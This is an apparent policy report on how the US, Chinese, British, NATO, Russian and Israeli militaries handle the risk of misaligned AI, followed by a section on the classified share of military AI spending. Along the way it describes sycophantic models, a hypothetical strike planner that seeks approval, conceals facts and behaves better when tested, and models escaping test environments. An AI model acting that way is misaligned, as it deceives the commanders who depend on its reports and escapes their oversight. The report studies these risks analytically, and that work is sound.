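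A mild form of misalignment is also possible. Models learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and they often become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. An IBTimes UK article about an Army chatbot quotes an expert who thought this could be "particularly worrisome" in intelligence analysis. The article also cites Princeton research in which ordinary chatbot conversations made users more confident of what they already believed. If the analyst asked whether the ship was carrying nuclear components, a sycophantic model would have tended to say yes. This bias counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' broad definition, and is a weaker version of the strike planner's habit of seeking approval.

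Only the record of the conversation could show whether the model hallucinated or was being sycophantic, and nobody has published it. The remedy depends on the cause, because more accurate models should hallucinate less, but a more capable sycophantic model might produce a more convincing report. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that analysts should keep to the traditional practice of checking information against several sources. This would help in either case, and a similar check did work in this incident, but only after the aircraft had taken off.

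The military's later conduct is less reassuring. CNN reported in September, months after the near miss, that military and intelligence organisations still used different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying information that AI produces. Some units may have tightened their own rules, but the military had not adopted a common rule, even though the error had spread because other parts of the military trusted one unit's report.

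Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, discussed AI at a symposium in August, before the story came out. Defense One reports that he warned of hostile actors using simple AI tools to undermine leaders' confidence in digital information. He also complained, apparently with some humour, that his own staff's deepfakes had "plagued" him. By then, an analyst in his command had sent out false information without any enemy involvement. Bradley could hardly have described a secret near miss to an audience that included foreign officers and company representatives, so his omission is weak evidence of what he privately believed. He chose to present AI as an adversary's weapon, which matches how the officials in IST's survey ranked the threat.

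### The NSA's request to pause

The last case also began as a secret. VandeHei reports that since the summer of 2026 at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had been telling the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian testing office. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

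On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei also reports a request, but attributes it to the Trump administration in general and says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research and use it to break encryption.

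In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

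Three days later the NSA disputed the reports, maintaining that it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A pause in one narrow field would not slow AI in general, so the agency could say this truthfully even if it had requested one. The companies' restrictions also look similar to part of what the agency reportedly wanted, since limiting access to the findings leaves a small group working on them. Two news organisations with their own sources describe a request, so the agency probably made one in some form. The terms, and how far the companies complied, are much less certain.

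The danger in this case was misuse by an enemy. The models had done what their developers asked, and the NSA was worried by how well they did it. But protection against loss of control would require the same kind of decision. The NSA asked developers to stop useful work before any disaster, because of what AI might soon be able to do. It acted within months on a capability that nobody had yet demonstrated in full, although officials sometimes treat predictions about advanced AI as too speculative to act on.

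The decision was easier than a similar one about misalignment would be, for several reasons. The NSA probably understands encryption better than any other organisation, so it could judge the companies' warnings itself. It could also identify the enemy that would benefit and the systems that would be at risk. The pause would have set the companies back considerably but the agency very little, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as part of its job and would still have had access to the discoveries through a small team working closely with it. VandeHei calls the government's response "smart, proactive thinking", which seems right, but the NSA gave up none of its own capabilities.

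The request also shows how much the government depends on companies to volunteer bad news. While the Pentagon was defending its right to treat Anthropic as a security risk, its own code-breaking agency was relying on Anthropic to report discoveries the company could have kept to itself. The government would probably also depend on a company's voluntary report for early warning of a model with the wrong aims.

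### The commander's interest in control

Militaries might guard against unfriendly AI without ever using the term, because commanders hate unpredictable weapons. Commanders answer for everything their force does, and their plans depend on each part of it behaving as expected. A drone that chooses its own targets may well choose friendly troops. Armies also put great effort into getting armed people to follow orders, so it would be strange if they didn't expect the same of machines. On this view, a general would reject a system that resists correction even without having read AI safety writers such as Yudkowsky.

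Some of the evidence supports this. The officers in Lushenko's experiment put more trust in systems that shared control with people than in fully autonomous ones. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon removed a model merely because it might not follow instructions. Semafor reports that the Army is building its own chatbot, VictorBot, and training it on internal information from the conflicts in Ukraine and Iran. A military that trains its own model has more control over the information used to train it and the requests it will refuse.

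History suggests that militaries' interest in predictable weapons is real but limited. When the British first used poison gas, at Loos in 1915, the wind blew some of it back over their own trenches. They kept using gas and found better ways to deliver it, and both sides used it until the end of the war. Commanders had wanted a predictable weapon, but they preferred improving an unpredictable one to having none.

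Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Their designers wanted a weapon that would always work when a president ordered it and never go off otherwise. In the 1960s civilian officials wanted coded locks on the weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The US Air Force's Strategic Air Command resisted locks on its own bombers and missiles for years, because a lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. Its commanders cared a great deal about control, but they worried more about a weapon failing to fire than about one firing without permission. In the end civilians had to press for the locks.

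The pressure to field AI shows the same imbalance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the investigation of a late-February missile strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed a note from an intelligence analyst and that its systems did not exchange information. The strike came in the first war in which American forces reportedly used AI to select targets at scale, and the military now looks to AI to fix these problems. That could be the right answer, since software can read every note in a file more reliably than tired people can. But commanders are responding to a deadly failure by planning to rely more on systems they have trouble checking.

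Military plans can outpace funding as well as testing. Defense One reports that Hegseth's new command for autonomous warfare, AUTOWARCOM, was to get its initial funding from a bill that might not pass. A new command that has to prove its worth quickly is poorly placed to hold systems back.

A commander can sincerely want obedient machines and still have good personal reasons to accept one before anybody has shown that it is obedient. Delaying an AI planner for six months immediately means slower targeting and awkward questions from superiors who track deployment every month. Fielding it early hurts the commander only if it fails visibly during that commander's tour, and officers often change jobs every two or three years. If the planner escapes onto civilian networks, most of the harm falls on people outside the military.

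Commanders also can't act on faults they don't see. If the strike planner concealed something important in one plan out of every 500, and these faults occurred independently, an officer who examined 100 plans in detail would have about an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong (0.998 multiplied by itself 100 times). At the same rate, the Iran campaign's 13,000 or so targets would involve about 26 concealments, assuming one plan per target. The officer would be even less likely to find a fault if the planner behaved better when it detected a test.

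An obedient model also doesn't necessarily have the right aims. A commander might well prefer the approval-seeking planner to a more awkward model that kept mentioning the family on the second floor. The military's interest in control therefore works best against open refusal, which is the easiest kind of disobedience to notice. The one model that the Pentagon is publicly known to have removed came from a company that had stated its limits in advance.

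The officers who nearly boarded the Chinese ship now have good reason to ask where the next report came from. Most of their colleagues seem to have heard about the near miss months later, if at all. The Senate's draft defence act proposes a repository of near misses, which would let commanders learn from each other's mistakes.

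## How other countries' militaries treat the risk

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish a surprising amount about losing control of AI, though official editors approve much of it. Britain and NATO publish their rules for military AI, but much less about whether anyone follows them. Russia and Israel publish very little about their rules or compliance with them.

### What Chinese military writers worry about

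*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) examines all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, found that 132 of them discussed military uses of AI. Some of the writers worried that unmanned weapons could act against their operators' intentions, that biased training data could cause malfunctions, and that fast machines could escalate a crisis before politicians could respond. Takagi concluded that the PLA knows the dangers well and describes them much as American writers do.

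Chinese writers are just as vague about whether the cause would be a bad sensor or a bad goal. The one article Takagi describes in any detail recommends preventing flaws in design and manufacture, which sounds like advice about reliability.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about obstacles to military AI. The Chinese writers complained that nobody could explain a neural network's answers, that hackers could corrupt its data, and that the PLA had little combat data because China had not fought a war in over four decades. Bresnick's list of example concerns about trust has eight entries about explaining AI's behaviour and two about controlling it. One of those two is a warning that people may be unable to control AI completely and that this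 could endanger society. The list is only a selection, but runaway AI was evidently a minor theme.

More recent articles come closer to describing misalignment. In June 2026 a PLA Daily writer called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to command decisions, Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*. The writer said training methods and human feedback lead models to endorse a user's errors, distort assessments and ignore alternatives. This is nearly the same fault as in the strike planner that learned to seek officers' approval, and Hegseth's AI strategy contains no similar warning.

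The most direct discussion of unfriendly AI appeared in PLA Daily in January 2025. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) asked whether people could supervise an AI that surpassed them. They cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said he had never seen a less intelligent thing control a more intelligent one. They wrote that AI must be "aligned" to human values and remain under human control. Rong and Hu both taught at China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu, a major general, designed the PLA's first large computer war-gaming system.

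That is good evidence that at least one influential part of the PLA believed in the risk. But the article left the question of control open and ended by urging readers to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI. Its English translator could find no follow-up, and later PLA writing turned to practical matters such as buying and connecting AI systems.

### Propaganda, debate or policy

Some Chinese statements are plainly aimed at foreigners. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, said that people must control all relevant weapons to avoid "technological runaway". China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of AI and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. That question gave him an obvious reason to sound more responsible than the Americans.

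In 2018, Chinese diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons proposed a definition that included two unusual features: nobody can stop the weapon once it starts, and it teaches itself new abilities beyond what people expected. That is a fair description of a weapon with unfriendly AI, and of something close to loss of control. But critics rightly pointed out that a ban on such weapons would not constrain China, because no army wants a weapon it can't switch off. The diplomats' definition would have left nearly every weapon China's military might build outside the ban.

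The journal articles are harder to dismiss as propaganda. Chinese specialists wrote them in Chinese for their peers, and admitted embarrassing weaknesses that propaganda aimed at Washington would probably leave out, such as military records that exist only on paper. Bresnick thinks these specialists probably didn't misrepresent the technology intentionally, but doesn't claim that anyone in command listened to them. Censorship may also have removed the bluntest articles.

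Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles published from 2018 to mid-2026 in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The number of articles stating that a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which runs the PLA, and prints nothing without approval. Lim therefore treats the repetition as evidence of an institutional commitment, but not of sincerity.

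Articles affirming the commander's authority grew 3.4-fold, but all articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so the share affirming it rose only a little. The writers argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war, which would be just as true if an AI had perfect aims. An article printed on New Year's Eve 2024 made a similar case, calling for AI to remain "a tool guided by human judgment", as The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports.

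Senior officers also disagree in print about how much to delegate to AI. The Ukrainian-language *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Sizov, August 2026) describes an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, head of the PLA's army engineering university. Zhu wanted algorithms to create the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Takagi found writers in 2023 who expected AI to eventually dominate battlefield decisions and surpass most commanders.

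The articles probably reflect a real debate within the official position that commanders make the decisions, but it is much less certain that they reflect policy. When Bresnick wrote in 2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on how AI fits into its plans for "intelligentized" warfare, its term for war fought with AI. It also does not seem to have published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't check whether a Chinese programme manager has to prove that a weapon is controllable before buying it.

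### What the PLA buys

Procurement records are better evidence than newspaper articles of what the PLA wants, because companies have to be able to act on them. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They include requests for systems to help commanders choose targets, predict political unrest and control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances over 200 miles. Many set deadlines of only three to six months, which is about as rushed as anything in the Pentagon and leaves little time to test how a model behaves when it has no signs that it is being monitored.

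The study does not show that the PLA neglects safety. Probasco and colleagues focused on requests for command, sensing and targeting, left those for robots, education and training to later work, and had no classified documents. Most of the requests were for small sums and may have produced experiments that no unit ever used. A PLA laboratory could also be doing excellent work on deceptive models without having asked a company for help.

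The PLA is also buying the kind of AI that might pose this risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that CSET researchers found requests to install commercial language models from some of China's leading AI companies. In March 2026 the Chinese company DataExa launched MilClaw, a military version of an autonomous AI agent, according to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*. The launch doesn't show that the PLA has bought MilClaw.

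A military that adopts a commercial model also gets the model's flaws. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, got past the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. American companies had disclosed similar escapes that summer. If the PLA uses such models, it faces the same problem as the Pentagon, and a newspaper's insistence on the commander's authority won't solve it.

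China's politics may make passive loss of control more likely. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision aids partly because leaders distrust their officers' judgment. By early 2026, President Xi Jinping's purges had emptied five of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission. Lim argues that frightened officers will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that AI will learn from these false reports. An officer who has watched superiors disappear may also hesitate to overrule a machine whose advice the leadership likes. PLA Daily has discussed both faked data and the quality of AI's training data, but Lim found no article that connected the purges to military AI's data.

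### The civilian side in China

Chinese civilian officials have described loss of control in more detail than the military has. The country's internet regulator acknowledged in a September 2024 safety framework that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times. A revised version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In May 2026 the regulator told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Xi said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

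These statements do name the risk, and the rules on agents include measures for developers to take against it. But the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission rather than to an internet regulator, and it is unclear whether the rules apply to any military system. Sizov reports that Xi called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology in the same month that he spoke about human control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September about the danger that American models posed to China's infrastructure. American officials have also worried more readily about an enemy's AI than about their own.

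### From Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China have one well-known agreement on military AI. In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. China had previously resisted declaring this publicly, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

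The statement is weak evidence that either government fears unfriendly AI. According to The Edge Singapore, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He called human control a good place to start. Neither side gave up anything it was known to want, and the statement included no way to check compliance. Like the ban that American senators later proposed, it leaves open how much AI may shape the warnings and options a leader sees.

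*Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), from the British research institute Chatham House, argues more convincingly that the agreement was valuable because it showed major powers could agree on the subject at all. Little had happened since, and Chatham House suggested that Trump and Xi go on to discuss how AI errors could escalate a crisis. The two leaders then met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time.

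After their May summit in Beijing, the US and Chinese governments confirmed plans for a dialogue on AI. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said it would involve a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Such a protocol would address the misuse of AI rather than the risk of unfriendly AI.

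The September summit in Washington, held after the summer's escapes from test environments, was more relevant. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted a line to Beijing for this purpose. A channel is cheap to build and could be very useful, but it will only work if each side is willing to admit that it has lost control of an AI system and the other side believes it.

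AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 20, after a third meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as calling the technology "SI", short for Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI.

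The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions than the one in Lima, but keeping humans "involved" is a weaker commitment than keeping them in "control". An officer who approves eighty strike plans in one morning is involved in every decision, but may have little time to examine each plan. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Taken literally, the understanding would rule out weapons that Directive 3000.09 permits after a review, but neither military has announced that it is giving any up.

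### An amendment about China's precautions

American officials could judge these promises better if someone were assigned to study how China guards against losing control of AI. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed giving that job to a Pentagon office. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) would have required the office to assess China's progress in advanced AI, including its "efforts to prevent loss of control from such systems" and Communist Party leaders' attitudes towards the risk.

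The amendment covered much more than China. The office would also have assessed the dangers of "uncontrolled or misaligned" AI, reviewed research on models that deceive their developers, and checked whether the US government could detect the warning signs. It would have run classified and unclassified exercises, written response plans, and reported to Congress every 180 days. If Congress had passed the amendment and the Pentagon had staffed the office properly, the United States would have met the third degree of seriousness, with people and money explicitly assigned to misalignment.

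Moolenaar also wanted the office to identify the best ways to disrupt Chinese AI projects. The two tasks are hard to combine, because Chinese officials would have good reason to hide their safety work from an office that was also looking for ways to disrupt their projects.

The amendment does not seem to have become law, and it is unclear whether it ever reached a vote. Congress did create its steering committee on AGI in the same year's defence act, but with a vaguer mandate. In June 2026 Harrigan's amendment for the following year reused several of Moolenaar's ideas and some of the same phrases, which suggests they had not already become law.

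### Britain and NATO

In its 2021 National AI Strategy, a civilian document, the British government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The Ministry of Defence set out its own approach to AI the following year in five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. It also promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of how the systems around them used AI.

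JSP 936, published in November 2024, turns the five principles into instructions for "dependable" AI, covering systems from planning to disposal. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI. Teams must assess and record risks, and the most serious cases go to higher authority. Britain therefore has a general military rule with named people to carry it out, which the PLA has not shown in public.

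Dependability mostly means that a system performs as expected. The approval-seeking strike planner would breach the principles on understanding and reliability, but the breach would come to light only once someone noticed what the planner was leaving out. None of the five principles specifically requires checking whether a model has learned the wrong aim or behaves differently under test. A British officer could use JSP 936 to demand such a check, but could also comply without thinking of it, especially when hurried.

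Britain's expertise on misalignment is mostly in the AI Security Institute, a civilian body that tests frontier models and funds research on keeping them under control. When the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would assess frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. The link is promising because the laboratory knows the military systems and the institute knows how models misbehave. Neither has said much about their joint work, so it is unclear whether finding that a model is deceptive would stop a British commander from using the model.

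NATO adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. One of the strategy's six principles, governability, is close to the Pentagon's 2020 "governable" principle, and both rely on an off switch. The revised strategy calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI.

NATO members apply the shared principles differently. France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons, and Florence Parly, then its defence minister, said in 2019 that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade. The United States allows such weapons after a review. NATO can't overrule either country, because each ally decides which weapons to buy. NATO itself bought a version of Maven, the American targeting system, in March 2025, and boasted that the purchase had taken only six months.

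Rules written for reliability may not be enough for any of these militaries because, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a targeting system that has learned to pursue the wrong targets may get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. CNAS also warns that misalignment may be more likely in war, where models face situations unlike those in their training.

### Russia and Israel

There is too little evidence about Russia to conclude much. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he was talking about the advantage AI gives rather than about keeping it under control. Russian diplomats have argued that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 Russia and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a UN resolution on military AI. Russia does not seem to have made nuclear statements like those of Britain,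 France, the United States and China.

In an older case that points the other way, the Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s to ensure nuclear retaliation if an American attack killed the leadership. According to the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), designers considered letting a computer launch the missiles by itself, but the Soviet Union kept a few officers in a bunker to make the final decision. It accepted less certain retaliation to keep people in control, which is the fourth degree of seriousness. However, the fear was of a machine's error rather than unfriendly AI, and the decision is forty years old.

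Israel has used AI on a large scale in war, but most of what outsiders know about it comes from journalists. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, though they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts made independent checks.

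If the officers were right, this was passive loss of control involving fairly ordinary software. Their accounts concern error and haste, and do not show what the Israeli military thinks about a system with the wrong aims. No Russian insiders, named or unnamed, have given similarly detailed accounts. That may be more because talking to a reporter there is risky than because the two armies use AI differently.

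### The countries compared

The four degrees of seriousness produce many blanks outside the United States:

| | Belief | Naming | Resources | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Many surveyed officials, some officers | Presidential order requires "steerable" AI | Small, mostly for reliability | None clearly due to misalignment |
| China | Some senior military writers | PLA Daily, defence ministry and civilian regulators | Unknown for the PLA | None known |
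| Britain | Little public evidence from officers | Civilian strategy names it; military principles do not | Civilian institute linked to a defence laboratory | None known |
| NATO | Little public evidence | Principle on unintended behaviour | Plans for shared testing | None known |
| Russia | Unknown | No clear military statement | Unknown | Soviet precedent, about error |
| Israel | Unknown | No clear military statement | Unknown | None known |

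Chinese military writers have named the risk, describing sycophantic models and uncontrollable AGI in the army's own newspaper. Either article would also count as good evidence in this report if an American officer had published it in an official journal. Outsiders can follow the subject further at the Pentagon than in China's military, into budgets, staffing and tests.

American openness can make the US look either more concerned about the risk than other countries or more careless. Congress publishes draft legislation, including a detailed plan for studying misalignment that never became law, and auditors' public findings show how short of staff the Responsible AI Division was. There is no public count of how many people, if any, do such work in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA's newspaper repeatedly says that commanders make the decisions, but no public auditor checks how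 often they do.

The public record on China's military, already partial, is shrinking. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA procurement requests they had collected were no longer available online. A researcher who repeated their work today would find far fewer requests, even if the PLA had not changed what it buys.

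## How much military AI work is classified

No government seems to publish the share of its military AI work that is secret. The Pentagon may not know its own share, since officials told GAO that their count of 378 AI uses was probably too low. American budgets, patents and inventories put loose limits on the share, but none of them measures secret AI.

The classified share of military AI work also depends on how it is measured. GenAI.mil offers commercial models on both unclassified and classified networks. When an officer uses one of them to plan a strike, the plan is secret even though the model is an ordinary product. The secret part of this work would be small if measured by spending, because a software licence is cheap, but it might be large if measured by the number of important decisions involved.

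### Secret lines in the research budget

Each year the Pentagon sends Congress a list of the research it wants to pay for, and secret work appears there as "Classified Programs", with a price and no description. The latest list, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), allows a rough calculation of the secret share of all military research:

| Fiscal year | Classified programmes | All research | Classified share |
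|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $35.3 billion | $143.3 billion | 25% |
| 2026, with one-time money | $37.2 billion | $210.4 billion | 18% |
| 2027 request, with one-time money | $58.7 billion | $343.7 billion | 17% |
| 2027 request, regular budget only | $58.7 billion | $218.8 billion | 27% |

Funding for secret research would grow by 58% in a year, but its share of total research funding would fall slightly. The share would fall because the Pentagon also asked for $125 billion in one-time research money, and the whole classified line is in the regular budget.

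The one-time money is part of a $350 billion package that Trump wants Republicans to pass without Democratic votes. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, reported on November 12 that it was unclear whether enough Republicans supported it. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, so the final share may well be between 17% and 27%.

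That range covers all Pentagon research, including submarines, satellites and aircraft. It would apply to AI only if officials classified AI about as often as other technology. They might classify it less often because companies develop most of it in public, or more often because intelligence agencies use it heavily.

Secrecy also varies widely between the services. Only about 3% of the Army's research request is in its classified lines. The Air Force and Space Force together requested $74.3 billion in classified funding for 2027, including purchases and running costs as well as research, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending*. That is almost $20 billion more than in 2026, and the Space Force accounts for over half of the increase. Its classified research would triple, and spending on missile-tracking satellites would also rise sharply, according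 to Machi's *Fiscal 2027 Request Positions Space Force To Ramp Up R&D Portfolio*. Much of the growth in secret spending could therefore be for spacecraft.

For more than sixty years, the US Air Force's budget has included money that goes straight to other agencies, largely for secret intelligence programmes. This money will reach $52.3 billion in 2027 if Congress agrees. It could fund a secret AI project under an unremarkable name, and a reader of the published budget would have no way to find it. Air & Space Forces Magazine nonetheless considers the American defence budget among the most transparent in the world, so a similar calculation for China or Russia would be close to guesswork.

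### Intelligence spending

The United States has two intelligence budgets. The larger one, the National Intelligence Program, pays for the CIA and for services that several agencies share, such as satellite imagery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Military Intelligence Program pays for the Pentagon's own intelligence work. A 2007 law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to disclose the total that Congress appropriates for the national programme, but the office doesn't have to give a breakdown.

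The government requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Senate Report 119-51* gives the same figure for the 2026 request. Congress doesn't always provide what the agencies request. It appropriated $73.3 billion for 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025).

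The military programme is growing much faster. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* is for $50.0 billion, while Congress appropriated $30.9 billion for 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Pentagon won't say what the extra $19 billion is for. It could be for AI, but it could also be for new satellites or the war with Iran.

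The two requests total $131.9 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of secret AI spending because it includes translators' salaries and aircraft upkeep. It also overlaps with the classified money in the Pentagon's budget, so adding that money to the total would count some dollars twice.

### The public request for AI

The Pentagon's own figure for its AI spending also has problems. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports that the fiscal 2026 request was the first with a dedicated line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion. About 88% of it was for drones and uncrewed boats and submarines.

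The 2027 request is many times larger and uses different categories. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, puts AI and joint command and control at $58.5 billion, including $46 billion for government-owned computing centres. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists another $74.2 billion for drones and other autonomous systems, including $53.6 billion for a programme called Drone Dominance. More than half of the programme's money is for supplying drone units and stopping enemy drones, and some would pay for shipping containers, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

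Congress may reject much of this money. The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group received $225.9 million in 2026 and would receive $54.6 billion in 2027, but only $1 billion of the 2027 amount is in the regular budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). If Congress rejects the rest, the public total will fall sharply and the secret share will appear to rise, even though nothing more has been classified.

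The public figures also omit some AI. Lackey (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that commands buy most of their planning software with money from the accounts that fund training and maintenance. Lackey's company sells such software and wants Congress to pay for more of it, but the point about the accounts is true regardless. An AI strike planner bought this way could be unclassified and still not appear in any AI line of the budget.

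One item in the request is clearly both AI and secret. The Pentagon wants $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and further details are available only to people with a higher clearance. The item may be connected with Project Grant, one of seven leading projects in Hegseth's AI strategy, which he vaguely described as turning deterrence into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".

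These numbers give a crude range for the secret share in 2027. If the $58.5 billion for AI and joint command includes the $2.4 billion, and nothing else secret involves AI, the share is about 4%. If instead all $58.7 billion of classified research is for AI, the share is about 52%. Neither assumption is believable, and the calculation leaves out the intelligence agencies and the drones, but it shows that the public figures are consistent with a wide range of secret shares.

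### A headline from 2015

A December 2015 article from the Future of Life Institute shows how easy it is to get such numbers wrong. In *Pentagon Seeks $12 -$15 Billion for AI Weapons Research*, Conn (2015) wrote that the Pentagon was requesting $12 to $15 billion "for the development of AI weapons". She compared this with the $1 billion that Elon Musk and others had just promised to a new organisation, OpenAI, so the military seemed to be outspending OpenAI's founders by at least twelve to one.

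The figure came from Reuters, but it covered much more than AI. The money was "to fund war gaming, experimentation and the demonstration of new technologies" that would keep the United States ahead of China and Russia. Those technologies included autonomous weapons and machine learning, but the money could also have gone to a war game about submarines, and nobody had said how much of it was for AI.

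Conn quoted the Reuters sentence in full and linked to the story, so a careful reader could have caught the mistake. But people remember headlines, and this one was hard to correct because the research was secret. Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, had also said that he wanted competitors to wonder "what's behind the black curtain". An official who hopes to worry China has little reason to tell the press that the AI budget is smaller than people think.

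People could easily make the same mistake today with the $58.7 billion for classified research or the $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare. Anyone who sees a very large figure for secret military AI should check whether the original source mentions AI, and whether Congress has provided the money or the Pentagon has only requested it.

### Patents and inventories

Under a 1951 law, the US patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says that publication would harm national security. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s. Each order lasts a year, but agencies can renew it, so many concern old inventions.

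The government doesn't publish how many patent secrecy orders involve AI, and the number would be a poor measure of how much military AI work is secret. AI developers protect a model mainly by keeping its code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) secret rather than patenting it. No one would patent a finding that an AI planner hides things from officers, either.

An inventory of projects would be more useful, and the Pentagon has tried to make one. In 2022 GAO examined a list of 685 AI projects that the department had drawn up by April 2021. The list covered only unclassified projects funded from the research and procurement budgets, so it left out secret work and the planning software that commands buy from their operating accounts. The later count of 378 uses can't be compared directly with the 685 projects, because one project can produce several uses and many produce none.

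Civilian agencies have to be more open about AI than the Pentagon. Since 2020 the White House has told them to publish annual inventories of how they use it. Guidance from the White House budget office excuses the Pentagon from listing individual uses and exempts the intelligence agencies. It also excludes AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes weapons, command networks and intelligence systems. Not all of these systems are classified, so a system's absence from an inventory doesn't show that it is secret.

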